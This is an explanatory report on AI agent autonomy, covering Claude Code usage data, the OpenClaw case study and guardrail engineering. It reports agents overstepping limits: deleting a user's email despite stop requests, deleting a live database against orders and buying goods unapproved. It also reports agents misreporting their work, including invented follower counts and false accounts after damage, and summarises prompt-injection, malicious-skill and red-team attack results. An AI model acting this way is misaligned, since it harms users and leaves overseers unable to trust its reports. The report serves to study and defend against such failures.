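People also distinguish between tasks. In August 2026, 65% of Americans said they definitely wouldn't let AI fly their plane without human oversight, according to YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*. Of the tasks in that poll, they were most willing to let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase, but only 28% would do so. Much of this is opinion about products the respondents have never tried. In the December poll, 30% said they hadn't used AI at all.

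### What people do with a coding agent

Usage records show what people allow once they are using an agent. The most detailed records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers whole Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, from the service through which other companies build products on Claude. The researchers couldn't join the sampled actions into sessions. Claude did much of the classifying because privacy rules kept staff from reading the data.

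New users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and start watching the work, ready to step in.

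That explanation is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Automatic approval may rise partly because people who have bad experiences with agents stop using them. Someone like Luo, who swore off agents after losing client reports, would not be in the data at session 750.

The longest stretches of work, measured at the 99.9th percentile, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than these times. The median turn took about 45 seconds throughout. From mid-January, the longest stretches became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled.

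In the sample of single actions, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

A small share of actions can still affect a large share of jobs. If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible were spread evenly, a job of 40 actions would have about a 27% chance of including at least one. They surely aren't spread evenly, because an agent that answers customers sends many emails while one that edits code may never send any. Most irreversible actions are also harmless, as most emails are, so the 0.8% figure can't be used to estimate how often agents do irreversible damage.

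Newer records suggest that people are giving agents more freedom, mostly when they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Novices in the subject got about five actions per prompt, and experts got about 12. Anthropic could verify success in 15% of sessions with novices, compared with 28–33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or above.

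By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). 62% of users had at some point either switched the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. This reflects both trust in the agent and weariness with prompts. In August, Anthropic began replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer by default, so later figures will reflect the company's choice as well as its users' choices.

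### How both sides can be right

Anthropic concluded from the February study that models could handle more freedom than people give them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* limited their agents' freedom because they couldn't rely on them, which seems to suggest the opposite. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) uses that finding to argue that models weren't yet reliable enough to work independently for long stretches.

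Anthropic's reasons for seeing an overhang are suggestive but not strong. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out, which could mean that users were slowly giving existing models freedom they could already handle. It could also mean that users were learning which jobs were safe to leave alone, which would reveal little about the other jobs. Inside the company, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic released stronger models in those months, so its staff may have given more freedom because the agent deserved more. (Anthropic also earns more when agents run for longer.)

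The February study also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long the tasks take people and Claude Code's is elapsed time. Even if both measured the same thing, the gap wouldn't show that users were too cautious. Under Ord's original formula, an agent with a five-hour half-life succeeds on 91% of 42-minute tasks, so a user who can tolerate no more than one failure in 11 would be right not to assign longer ones.

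Still, an agent can deserve more freedom on most of its work and need supervision on the rest. Suppose 200 engineers at a firm each give an agent 50 tasks in a year. It succeeds at 98% of them, and each success saves $20. Most failures cost $10 to fix, but in one task out of 2,000 the agent wipes a live database, which costs $100,000. Over 10,000 tasks, the successes save $196,000 and the ordinary failures cost about $2,000. The five wiped databases cost $500,000, so the firm loses about $306,000 overall.

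At least 195 of the engineers never see a database wiped. A typical engineer sees 49 successes and one cheap failure, and reasonably thinks the agent could do more without supervision. The manager who pays for the databases thinks the agent already has too much freedom. If the firm removes the agent's access to live databases and nothing else changes, the five database wipes become cheap failures and the firm gains about $194,000. The firm could then let the engineers stop approving most of the remaining steps.

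The severe failures in this example are invented, but similar ones happen. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Depending on how the user handled approvals, 2.4% to 6.3% of these sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The rate across all sessions is probably much lower, since the safety system selects suspicious ones.

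The two studies also looked at different work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's larger sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent. A programmer can run code to see whether it works and discard it if it doesn't, but the insurance team had no such test. Anthropic notes that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take real effort.

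Firms sometimes hold back agents that may well be good enough because they can't establish that they are. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies, four of which had built more advanced agents than they were willing to put into regular use. One of the four, which works under safety regulation, had agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and drafted requirements. The company needed documented limits on a tool's behavior before using it for safety work, and the agents' output varied too much to provide them. A more capable model wouldn't remove that obstacle unless someone could also show where it fails.

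Programmers already give different actions different amounts of freedom. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Nearly all of those who answered the questions on permissions (98%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access. For deleting files, 69% were less willing, and 56% would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine. One interviewee's agent had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive. (The interviewee prefers to do any deleting by hand, and keeps backups.)

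The same survey contains some of the most direct support for the idea that guardrails make agents more useful. If the agent ran in an isolated environment, 82% of respondents said they would be more likely to grant a permission request, and 55% said the same if safeguards limited risky actions. The respondents were a small group of volunteers predicting their own behavior, but their answers fit the calculation about the wiped databases, in which limiting the worst outcome lets people worry less about the others. Even without such a limit, a third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approve requests by default.

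## Case study: how OpenClaw spread and what went wrong

Users of Claude Code tended to loosen its permission checks as they gained experience. OpenClaw, the open-source agent on which Tencent built QClaw, needs broad access to a computer from the start. Many people who installed it in early 2026 had no technical background, so its history shows what users do when a useful agent is released before its guardrails are in place.

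### A harness on the user's own computer

OpenClaw is a harness that normally runs on the user's own machine, while the model it uses runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. People give it orders through the messaging apps they use to talk to friends, such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

Say somebody on a train texts OpenClaw to move a dentist's appointment. A component called the gateway receives the message and matches it to the right conversation. Another component, the runtime, adds recent messages, stored memories and information about skills, and sends everything to the model. The model and the runtime then go through the usual agent cycle until the job is done. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, describe this architecture in more detail. (Running the harness at home doesn't keep the data at home. What the agent reads goes to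 the model's provider, unless the user runs the model locally too.)

The same design choices made OpenClaw convenient and dangerous. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) compared eight agent platforms in *ASTELD* and found that OpenClaw's tools ran with the full privileges of the user's account, so the agent could delete anything its owner could. It kept long-term memory in plain text files and reread them whenever it started. This let it remember a user's preferences for months, but it also preserved any bad instruction that got into the files. OpenClaw also stored passwords and access keys in plain text and had no default limit on how many steps it could take.

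OpenClaw prompts users for permission before some risky actions, such as running commands and deleting files. Users can answer "allow always", which stops the prompts. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that found most users had done this.

Skills come mainly from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In early 2026, publishing a skill there required only a week-old account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

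### From side project to lobster craze

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Warelay, short for WhatsApp relay. He later renamed it Clawdbot, after Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so he renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. A post on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, drew attention to it in January, and it soon attracted more Google searches than Claude Code, according to *Agents Unleashed*.

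GitHub users can star a project, which is roughly a public bookmark. OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in four days and had 247,000 by 2 March. The next day it overtook React, a website-building tool that had taken ten years to collect its 243,000. By late April it had more than 360,000. On 14 February, Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a nonprofit foundation would look after the project.

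People can star a project without using it, so stars don't measure use. The security company SecurityScorecard, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, counted 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States in mid-March. Li and colleagues, relying partly on online trackers, report more than three million monthly users for April. Growth or cloud versions that serve many people at once could explain some of the difference, but the gap is so wide that nobody really knows how many people were using OpenClaw.

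In China, where OpenClaw's red claw logo reminded people of crayfish, using it became known as "raising lobsters". A Beijing programmer's side business installing it grew within weeks to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders, and the shopping site Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales in March as people bought separate machines for their agents. A separate machine is also a crude sandbox if its owner doesn't connect it to their usual email and bank accounts. Steinberger told Bloomberg that people could be fired for using OpenClaw at some American companies and for not using it at many Chinese ones.

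### Cheap tokens, easy installs and subsidies

Agents use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chat conversation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the price of tokens largely determines who can afford one. jeffxiong's essay *Raising Claws* compares the Chinese company MiniMax's M2.5 model, at $0.30 per million tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, at $5. They scored 80.2% and 80.8%, respectively, on SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark. Someone whose agent uses ten million tokens a day would pay about $90 a month for the Chinese model and $1,500 for the American one. In *China’s Agentic AI Boom*, Interesse attributes the low prices to competition among Chinese providers and to DeepSeek's more efficient model designs.

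The task-value formula from the theory section shows which tasks this made worthwhile. A daily news digest might be worth $2 to its reader when it's good and cost $1 in wasted time when it isn't. If producing it costs $5, no success rate makes it worthwhile. At 30 cents, it's worthwhile if the agent gets it right more than 43% of the time. For the payment agent, where a mistake costs $500, the same saving only lowers the required success rate from about 97% to 96%. Cheap tokens therefore favored small jobs where mistakes hardly matter. But a standard OpenClaw installation has the same access to the owner's files whether the job is a news digest or a payroll, so people could put all those files at risk for a $2 digest.

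Installation was the other obstacle. Zou Hao, a lawyer, needed seven hours and two attempts to get the open-source version running, according to jeffxiong. Freelancers charged 50 to 700 yuan ($7 to $100) to install it. Tencent introduced QClaw on 9 March, and ByteDance and Alibaba released their own versions the same day. The AI company Zhipu followed a day later with a one-click installer. Cloud providers had reason to hurry, because a customer who sets up an agent on one company's servers tends to stay there for storage and computing.

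Installing OpenClaw had required technical knowledge, which served as an accidental guardrail. One of the project's maintainers warned that anyone who couldn't run a command line shouldn't be using it. The one-click versions let people install it without acquiring that knowledge.

Local governments in China also subsidized the use of agents. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered to cover 30% of a company's model costs, up to a million yuan a year, and to give grants of up to ten million yuan ($1.4 million) to companies run by a single founder with AI agents. The city of Wuxi offered up to five million yuan for robotics and industrial breakthroughs that use OpenClaw. A subsidy for model costs rewards a company for running agents more, whether or not they do the work properly. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic began charging Claude Code subscribers extra to connect to OpenClaw, citing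 engineering constraints.

### What went wrong

Some agents misread what their owners wanted, as QClaw apparently did when it erased the Shanghai consultant's reports. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, let OpenClaw manage her inbox, and it began deleting her email. She told it to stop three times, and in jeffxiong's account it kept deleting until she pulled the power cord. The model has to interpret a stop request sent through the chat like any other text, whereas cutting the power works regardless of its interpretation. Agents also misreported their own work. A content creator named Frank had an agent that claimed to have published five posts when it had published three and made up his follower growth.

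Other agents did things nobody had asked for. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up OpenClaw to explore what it could do and connected it to sites designed for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. Luo said the profile didn't represent him authentically. He had given the agent a vague goal and wide access, and it decided for itself what to do. This is harder to prevent than a misread instruction, because there may be no specific instruction to check the action against.

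Malicious skills were a separate problem, since a skill can do exactly what its author intended and still steal from the person who installs it. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues for the security company Snyk, examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace. It found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of them, or about 530 skills, and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Most of the critical issues were therefore not confirmed malware and may have been careless mistakes that an attacker could exploit.

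Other audits produced very different percentages, mostly because they counted different things. *ClawdPwned* identified 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, also one in 52. The security firm Koi found 341 among 2,857, or about 12%, after uncovering a coordinated campaign to plant them. Underhill (2026) reported in *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* that an audit by the company ClawSecure found substantive vulnerabilities in 41.7% of more than 2,890 popular skills.

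In announcing its audit, Snyk (2026) told anyone who had installed a skill in the past month that there was a 13% chance it contained a critical flaw. That would be true if people picked skills at random. If most people install the same few hundred skills, their risk depends on those few hundred and could be much higher or lower than 13%. (Snyk and ClawSecure both have a commercial interest in alarming numbers.)

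Many owners also left their agents open to strangers. By default the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but a wrong setting can open it to the internet. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune (2026) that people could accidentally give OpenClaw more authority than they realized. Interesse cites a Chinese government center that found nearly 23,000 users' assets exposed. Interesse also cites a separate count of more than 135,000 exposed installations worldwide in February, over 42,000 of which had weaknesses in how they checked a visitor's identity.

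Li and colleagues cite reports that more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet in late March. They give the same figure for all running installations. Together, the two numbers would mean that practically every copy was open to the public, which is hard to believe because the program was designed to accept only local connections. Some scans may have counted the same machine twice, or counted machines that no longer ran OpenClaw.

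OpenClaw could also be expensive to run. One user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. At the prices above, that is $10 with the American model and 60 cents with the Chinese one, so the cheap tokens that made agents more popular also made this kind of failure less expensive. Ordinary use could cost far more than such a failure. Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes a Chinese technology blogger who said that serious work costs tens or hundreds of yuan a day, and that top models might cost tens of thousands of yuan a month.

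### Model errors and everything else

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels, according to where the trouble arises. The levels fit OpenClaw's failures roughly like this:

| Level | What fails | Example from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model or another part produces a wrong result | An agent invents follower numbers |
| Operational loop | The agent skips a check, retries endlessly or doesn't stop | A stuck task uses two million tokens overnight |
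| Agentic conduct | The agent goes beyond what its user authorized | An agent creates a dating profile |
| Network and governance | Agents fail as a group, or the arrangements for overseeing them fail | A marketplace accepts skills with almost no vetting |

A more capable model would help most with the invented numbers. It might also retry less or better predict what its owner would object to, but a spending limit or narrower permissions would work with the model people already had. No improvement in the model would make ClawHub check who published skills, though a better model might refuse to follow the worst ones.

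One incident can involve failures at several levels. With Yue's inbox, the model may have misjudged which messages to delete, the loop didn't respond to a stop request, and the deletions went beyond what she had authorized. A firm that wants to prevent another such loss should ask which of these failures would have been easiest to fix, rather than which one "really" caused it. The easiest fix is probably a stop button that bypasses the model.

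These problems had appeared in a proprietary agent before OpenClaw. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen, for $31.43 including delivery and fees, without asking Fowler to approve the purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard, which required Operator to ask for confirmation before purchases, had failed.

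In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin had given his instruction only in conversation, and the agent still had permission to alter the database. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones automatically, so that an agent working on one couldn't damage the other.

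Replit and OpenAI each had paying customers, a brand and a single product to fix. When an anonymous author uses a skill to misuse a free agent that runs another company's model, it's much less clear who should fix the problem. That may be part of why OpenClaw's problems lasted longer.

### Many reports, no rate

We can't tell from these incidents how often OpenClaw fails. Pan and colleagues argue that researchers can identify causes from incident reports but can't establish rates, because nobody has recorded how much work the agents did without incident. They illustrate this with test data on self-driving cars in California from late 2017 to 2019. Waymo recorded 224 occasions on which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox recorded 58. But Waymo's cars drove so much farther that Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with 0.083.

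For agents, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of tasks or tool calls. If 100 people complained in a month that OpenClaw had destroyed something important, and three million users had each given it ten tasks, the rate would be one in 300,000 tasks. But if the only installations were the 134,000 that SecurityScorecard counted in China and the United States, each given ten tasks, and only one victim in 50 complained, the rate would be about one in 270. We therefore couldn't tell from the 100 complaints alone whether most people should use the agent or hardly anybody should.

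*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), from York University in Canada, is the most careful study of OpenClaw's reported problems. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from January to July 2026 on 13 OpenClaw-related Reddit forums. Two language models separately screened the posts for security concerns, and both flagged the same 1,218. People then reviewed those and kept 162. The researchers also kept 180 of the 358 reports that OpenClaw's developers had labeled as security issues on GitHub.

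They matched each report against a standard catalog of software weaknesses. Two people labeled every item independently, and a third settled disagreements. The 342 reports contained 521 instances of 59 kinds of weakness, which the researchers grouped as follows:

| Group | Instances | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Weak login checks and overly broad permissions |
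| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Private data that becomes visible to others |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that influences what the agent does |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Unsafe skills and other untrusted code |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services open to the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Runaway use of tokens or computing |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

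Akhond and colleagues argue that the last four groups need familiar remedies, such as spending limits and better logs. Access, injection and execution, which make up nearly two thirds of the total, are harder to fix because they come from how agents work. The model chooses which permissions to use, and outside text can influence that choice.

The shares show how often people reported each kind of problem, not how often it occurred. An exposed login page is easy to notice and write about, while someone whose agent quietly leaked a password may never learn of it. The study also looked only for security concerns, so it mostly leaves out ordinary mistakes like a misfiled document. The researchers describe their counts as lower bounds, and the true number could be much higher. They checked 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found nothing relevant, but a sample of that size can't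 rule out a miss rate of about 1.5%. Across about 24,000 rejected posts, that would be about 360 missed posts, more than twice the number they kept.

Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 pieces of advice from the comments under the Reddit posts and sorted them into seven groups. Limiting what the agent can access was the most common, at 27%, followed by isolating it (17%), monitoring it (14%) and vetting skills (12%). Only about 10% of the advice relied on a person to catch mistakes by approving actions, and managing passwords and restricting network access each made up about the same share. One user suggested giving the agent its own GitHub credentials that only allow it to propose changes to code.

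The researchers think the constant repetition of such advice shows that users were making up for safeguards that OpenClaw lacked. The developers weren't idle, though. They had closed 137 of the 180 GitHub issues by the time of the study, and one of the fixes displayed pending actions for the user to approve. (Closing an issue doesn't always mean fixing it.)

### Same model, different harness

Controlled tests can measure how often deliberate attacks succeed. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 test cases against OpenClaw and five commercial versions of it, including QClaw. All six showed substantial security risk. Attempts to get an agent to gather information about its surroundings succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. More damaging attacks succeeded less often, but no agent blocked them consistently.

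The harness mattered as well as the model. Wang, Gao and colleagues ran Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model in OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, Moonshot's own version. In tests of whether an attacker could spread from one machine to others, attacks succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% of the time in KimiClaw. The researchers attribute the difference to KimiClaw's deeper connections to tools and more permissive behavior. KimiClaw had a filter that blocked messages containing certain sensitive terms, but it evidently didn't offset the added risk.

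The 205 cases are spread across 13 categories, or about 16 per category, so a few chance results could shift any of these percentages a lot. The difference between the two harnesses is also among the largest that the researchers highlight. A success rate against deliberate attacks doesn't measure how often an agent deletes the wrong folder in ordinary use. But the comparison is good evidence that buyers can't judge an agent's safety by the model it uses, and that a company's packaged version may be less safe than the free original.

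### Did users want something safer?

OpenClaw's growth in its first months counts against the premise that buyers pay for reliability and control, because the project kept growing after public warnings about its security. Snyk's audit dates from 5 February 2026, and Koi disclosed the campaign of malicious skills two days later. OpenClaw had about 190,000 stars on 12 February and 335,000 by 24 March.

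Most new users probably never saw an audit, and those who did had few good alternatives. None of the eight platforms that Li and colleagues compared combined installation on a personal computer with the security that large companies expect. Someone who wanted an agent on a laptop in February could accept OpenClaw's risks or go without. OpenClaw's popularity shows that many people wouldn't wait for something safer, but because it was free, it doesn't show that they would refuse to pay for it.

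The backlash is better evidence for the premise. Some users reportedly paid to have OpenClaw installed, then paid to have it removed within weeks. Global Voices reports that official warnings drove many others to Chinese companies' versions, which they saw as safer or easier to control. But two of those versions, QClaw and KimiClaw, did poorly in the tests by Wang, Gao and colleagues. If people will pay for safety but can't recognize it, a company can charge more on the strength of a familiar brand and a reassuring description, and has less reason to make its product safer.

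Developers responded to the same worries. More than 50 offshoots of OpenClaw appeared within three months. Li and colleagues found that they mainly changed its security, how it executes tasks and where it runs. NanoClaw, for example, keeps each agent in a container, a type of sandbox. By late April it had about 28,000 stars, less than a tenth of OpenClaw's total. The most popular offshoot, Nanobot, had over 37,000 and mainly offered smaller, simpler code. A small program is easier to inspect for flaws, but many of the people who starred Nanobot may just have wanted software that could run on an older laptop.

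Businesses were choosier. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw had no customers among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, while about 400 companies used LangGraph, a framework for building agents with less than a tenth as many stars. LangGraph lets developers pause an agent, inspect what it has done and step in. The comparison is a little unfair, since a free program has no customers in the usual sense, and employees may have used OpenClaw without telling anyone. Still, Tencent evidently saw a market for more control and built ClawPro, a version for companies that manages more tightly who can do what. The first trial drew 200 organizations.

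Microsoft followed the same pattern. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing its own product based on it. Demand was strong enough that even a company alarmed by the risks preferred to adapt OpenClaw rather than reject it. Mass use of OpenClaw came before the safety work, which suggests that buyers do come to want reliability, but often only after they or someone they know has lost something.

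### What version 2.0 left switched off

The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. It made installation faster, redesigned the interface and let several people share a session in the cloud. It also fixed one of the most common problems by making the installer stop before it sets up an agent that strangers could reach over the network without logging in, as Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* explains.

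OpenClaw's sandbox for untrusted code was still off by default. The Register, a technology news site, also pointed out that the new store for passwords and keys didn't encrypt them on disk. The shared sessions had settings for who could read or take part, but the developers warned that these were not a security boundary. The Register's reviewer concluded that version 2.0 made OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default.

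People rarely change default settings, so most users will leave the sandbox off if it starts that way. The newcomers whom easy installation attracts are the least likely to know that this setting matters, and may not even know it exists. Leaving the sandbox off does have a benefit, since an agent can't organize files it can't reach, and a newcomer whose first request fails may give up. But an expert who wants full access can switch a sandbox off in a minute.

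Some of the pressure to improve OpenClaw's security came from businesses. In its own account of its security work, OpenClaw credits Atlassian and other corporate partners with pushing for better records of what agents do, clearer limits on identity and safer handling of passwords. The chip company NVIDIA contributed engineers and worked on NemoClaw, a related security project. This supports the idea that serious buyers lead developers to add controls, even to a free product.

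Later releases have continued to add features. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, released in October, lists full backups, a way to find installed skills, and support for a new kind of app among its main additions, but not sandboxing by default. Backups can make some failures easier to undo, but they don't help once a password has leaked.

A test from the same month suggests that the old problem remained. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) reports that a tester ran version 2026.9.3, a September release, on a Mac mini with a small model, and the agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder. Before starting, the tester ran OpenClaw's built-in security check, which listed the disabled sandbox as a critical problem. ClawBeat's page only summarizes the tester's article, and the test covered a single machine, so this is weak evidence about OpenClaw in general.

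## Engineering reports: how guardrails work and what they cost

Summer Yue had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her email anyway. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the incident to show that a plain-language instruction isn't necessarily an enforced boundary.

An instruction is only one of the many pieces of text that influence a model's output. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. In 56 of these, the model failed to follow explicit instructions. Sometimes it ignored them, but in 28 cases they had dropped out of its context. A model can process only so much text at once, so the harness condenses the early part of a long session and may drop the user's rule,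 which even a better model couldn't then follow.

A limit outside the model doesn't depend on the model's memory or judgment. If a mail server accepts only requests to read and archive messages, it rejects a deletion whatever the model has read or forgotten. But such limits are cruder than written instructions. "Keep anything from my accountant" takes one sentence to write but is hard to turn into a server permission, so it makes sense to use both instructions and external limits. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. In its *Case Study* (2026) on OpenClaw, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends keeping the off switch, the network rules and the logs in a separate system that the agent can't modify.

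### "Clean up my inbox"

Suppose a user with 4,000 messages gives an agent that request. The agent plans to archive newsletters, delete old messages and run a small script to sort the attachments. Seven guardrails could apply to this plan.

The agent needs credentials, the digital keys that identify it to the mail server. The server checks whether the key attached to each request permits that request. A key that doesn't permit deletion blocks every deletion, whether the model made a mistake or followed a stranger's hidden instructions. It doesn't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as archiving an unpaid invoice. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar setting that lets Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, read and write files but not delete them. That helps less than it might seem to, because overwriting and other harmful writes made up 44% of the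 operations in the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, and deletions 39%.

Once the attachments are on the user's computer, a sandbox checks whether each file the sorting script tries to open, or each network address it tries to reach, is inside the boundary. This keeps the script out of the user's tax records but, like the folder limit in Tencent's WorkBuddy, doesn't protect files inside the boundary. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, 42% of the cases involved harm outside the agent's project folder, so a sandbox around that folder would not have helped in most of the other cases.

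A rule-based allowlist checks the text of a proposed command against a list of allowed commands. The agent can search the inbox, which is on the list, but has to wait before forwarding a message, which isn't. The check is fast and predictable, but the text of a command may not reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that tidies up a software project before rebuilding it. The command deletes only temporary files in one project, but it deletes the source code and its history in another, where the project's settings define "tidy" differently. The user's sorting script could also do something that the command to run it doesn't show.

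The mail server, the sandbox and the allowlist work the same way whatever the user meant. A classifier, usually a second model, compares the proposed action with the request. It might stop an agent from deleting 3,000 messages because "clean up" could have meant "archive". Anthropic's engineers built their classifier partly around such cases. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. But a classifier can misread the request as the agent did.

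A permission prompt leaves the decision to the user, so it can catch mistakes that depend on something only the user knows, such as that the messages from 2019 are evidence in a lawsuit. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that, for agents in general, the action itself may not contain the information a person needs to spot a problem. Moving 50 messages to the Trash looks harmless unless the user remembers that a weekly routine empties it. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action.

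A log records every action but doesn't decide whether to allow it. The user can check it afterwards to see which 300 messages disappeared. The harness should write the log, because the model's own account is unreliable. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account. Even an accurate log may not reveal a theft. Anthropic warns that if hidden instructions lead an agent to send data to an attacker, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. By default, OpenClaw also writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer empties when it restarts.

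Finally, an undo step keeps the old state so that the user can restore it. It works whatever caused the mistake, as long as somebody notices in time, but it can't unsend a message or make a leaked password secret again. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, 40% of the damage with a known outcome was at least partly permanent, 31% was easy to reverse, and the rest took substantial effort to reverse.

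Their remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. When Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS on 102 tasks of the same kind and relied on the agent alone to notice the damage, 35% ended in harm, so the user's final review matters.

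### Why people stop reading the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Perplexity, another AI company, has identified the same weakness.

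A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. If 97 of every 100 proposed actions are fine, a perfect reviewer accepts 97. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. One permission prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while its classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

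Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but most testers approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and someone guarding a client's database might read more carefully.

People did better in Yan's study, in which 113 adults from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the participants' task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these out-of-scope actions. Each prompt described the action in everyday words, and more than a third of the prompts were for unwanted actions, so reading them was useful much more often than it is for a programmer. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

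Another 35 participants wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but when the agent asked about an unwanted action, they usually approved it. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, though they reported feeling about as much in control as the other participants.

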